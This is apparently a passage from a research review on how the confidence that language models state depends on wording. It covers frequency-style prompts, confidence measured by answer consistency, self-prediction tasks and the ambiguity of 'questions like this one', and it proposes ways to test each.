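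A count estimate covers many questions instead of one, and it is a frequency instead of a probability. An experimenter could separate these two differences by showing the model one question and asking, "Out of 100 questions like this one, how many would you answer correctly?" No study seems to have compared this wording with ordinary confidence on the same questions. The closest is probably the experiment in the previous section that showed models two examples and asked about 100 unseen questions of the same kind.

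In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), 100 is the number of times the researchers put the same question to a model. They treated the share of attempts that gave a particular answer as the model's confidence in that answer. The model doesn't estimate anything itself. The share measures consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would get a confidence of 100%.

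*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) shows the model a question together with the right answer and asks it to estimate how likely its own answer would be to match. The paper then compares this estimate with the share of correct answers over repeated attempts. Since the model already has the right answer, it can't do well just by knowing more about the subject and has to predict its own behavior.

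Frequency wording might change the number simply because the format is different. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a scale from 0 to 100 with labels such as "mostly guessing" and concluded that stated confidence depends on the format. When Cacioli had seven models choose from ten labels instead of giving a percentage, the share of questions they answered correctly fell below 5% for five of them. An experiment would therefore need several versions of each wording and a check that the answers stayed the same.

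The phrase "like this one" is also ambiguous. For a question about the capital of Australia, it could mean questions about capitals, about geography, or about facts that people often get wrong. A model might be 95% sure of "Canberra" and expect to get 80 out of 100 questions about capitals right, and both estimates could be accurate. The experimenter could remove the ambiguity by drawing all the questions at random from one defined set and telling the model so. The model's frequency estimates and its confidence on each question should then have the same average over the whole set. If the frequency estimates were lower on average and matched the model's count for the batch, asking for a frequency would be enough to produce the gap. If they matched its averaged confidence instead, the cause would more likely be something about judging many questions at once.
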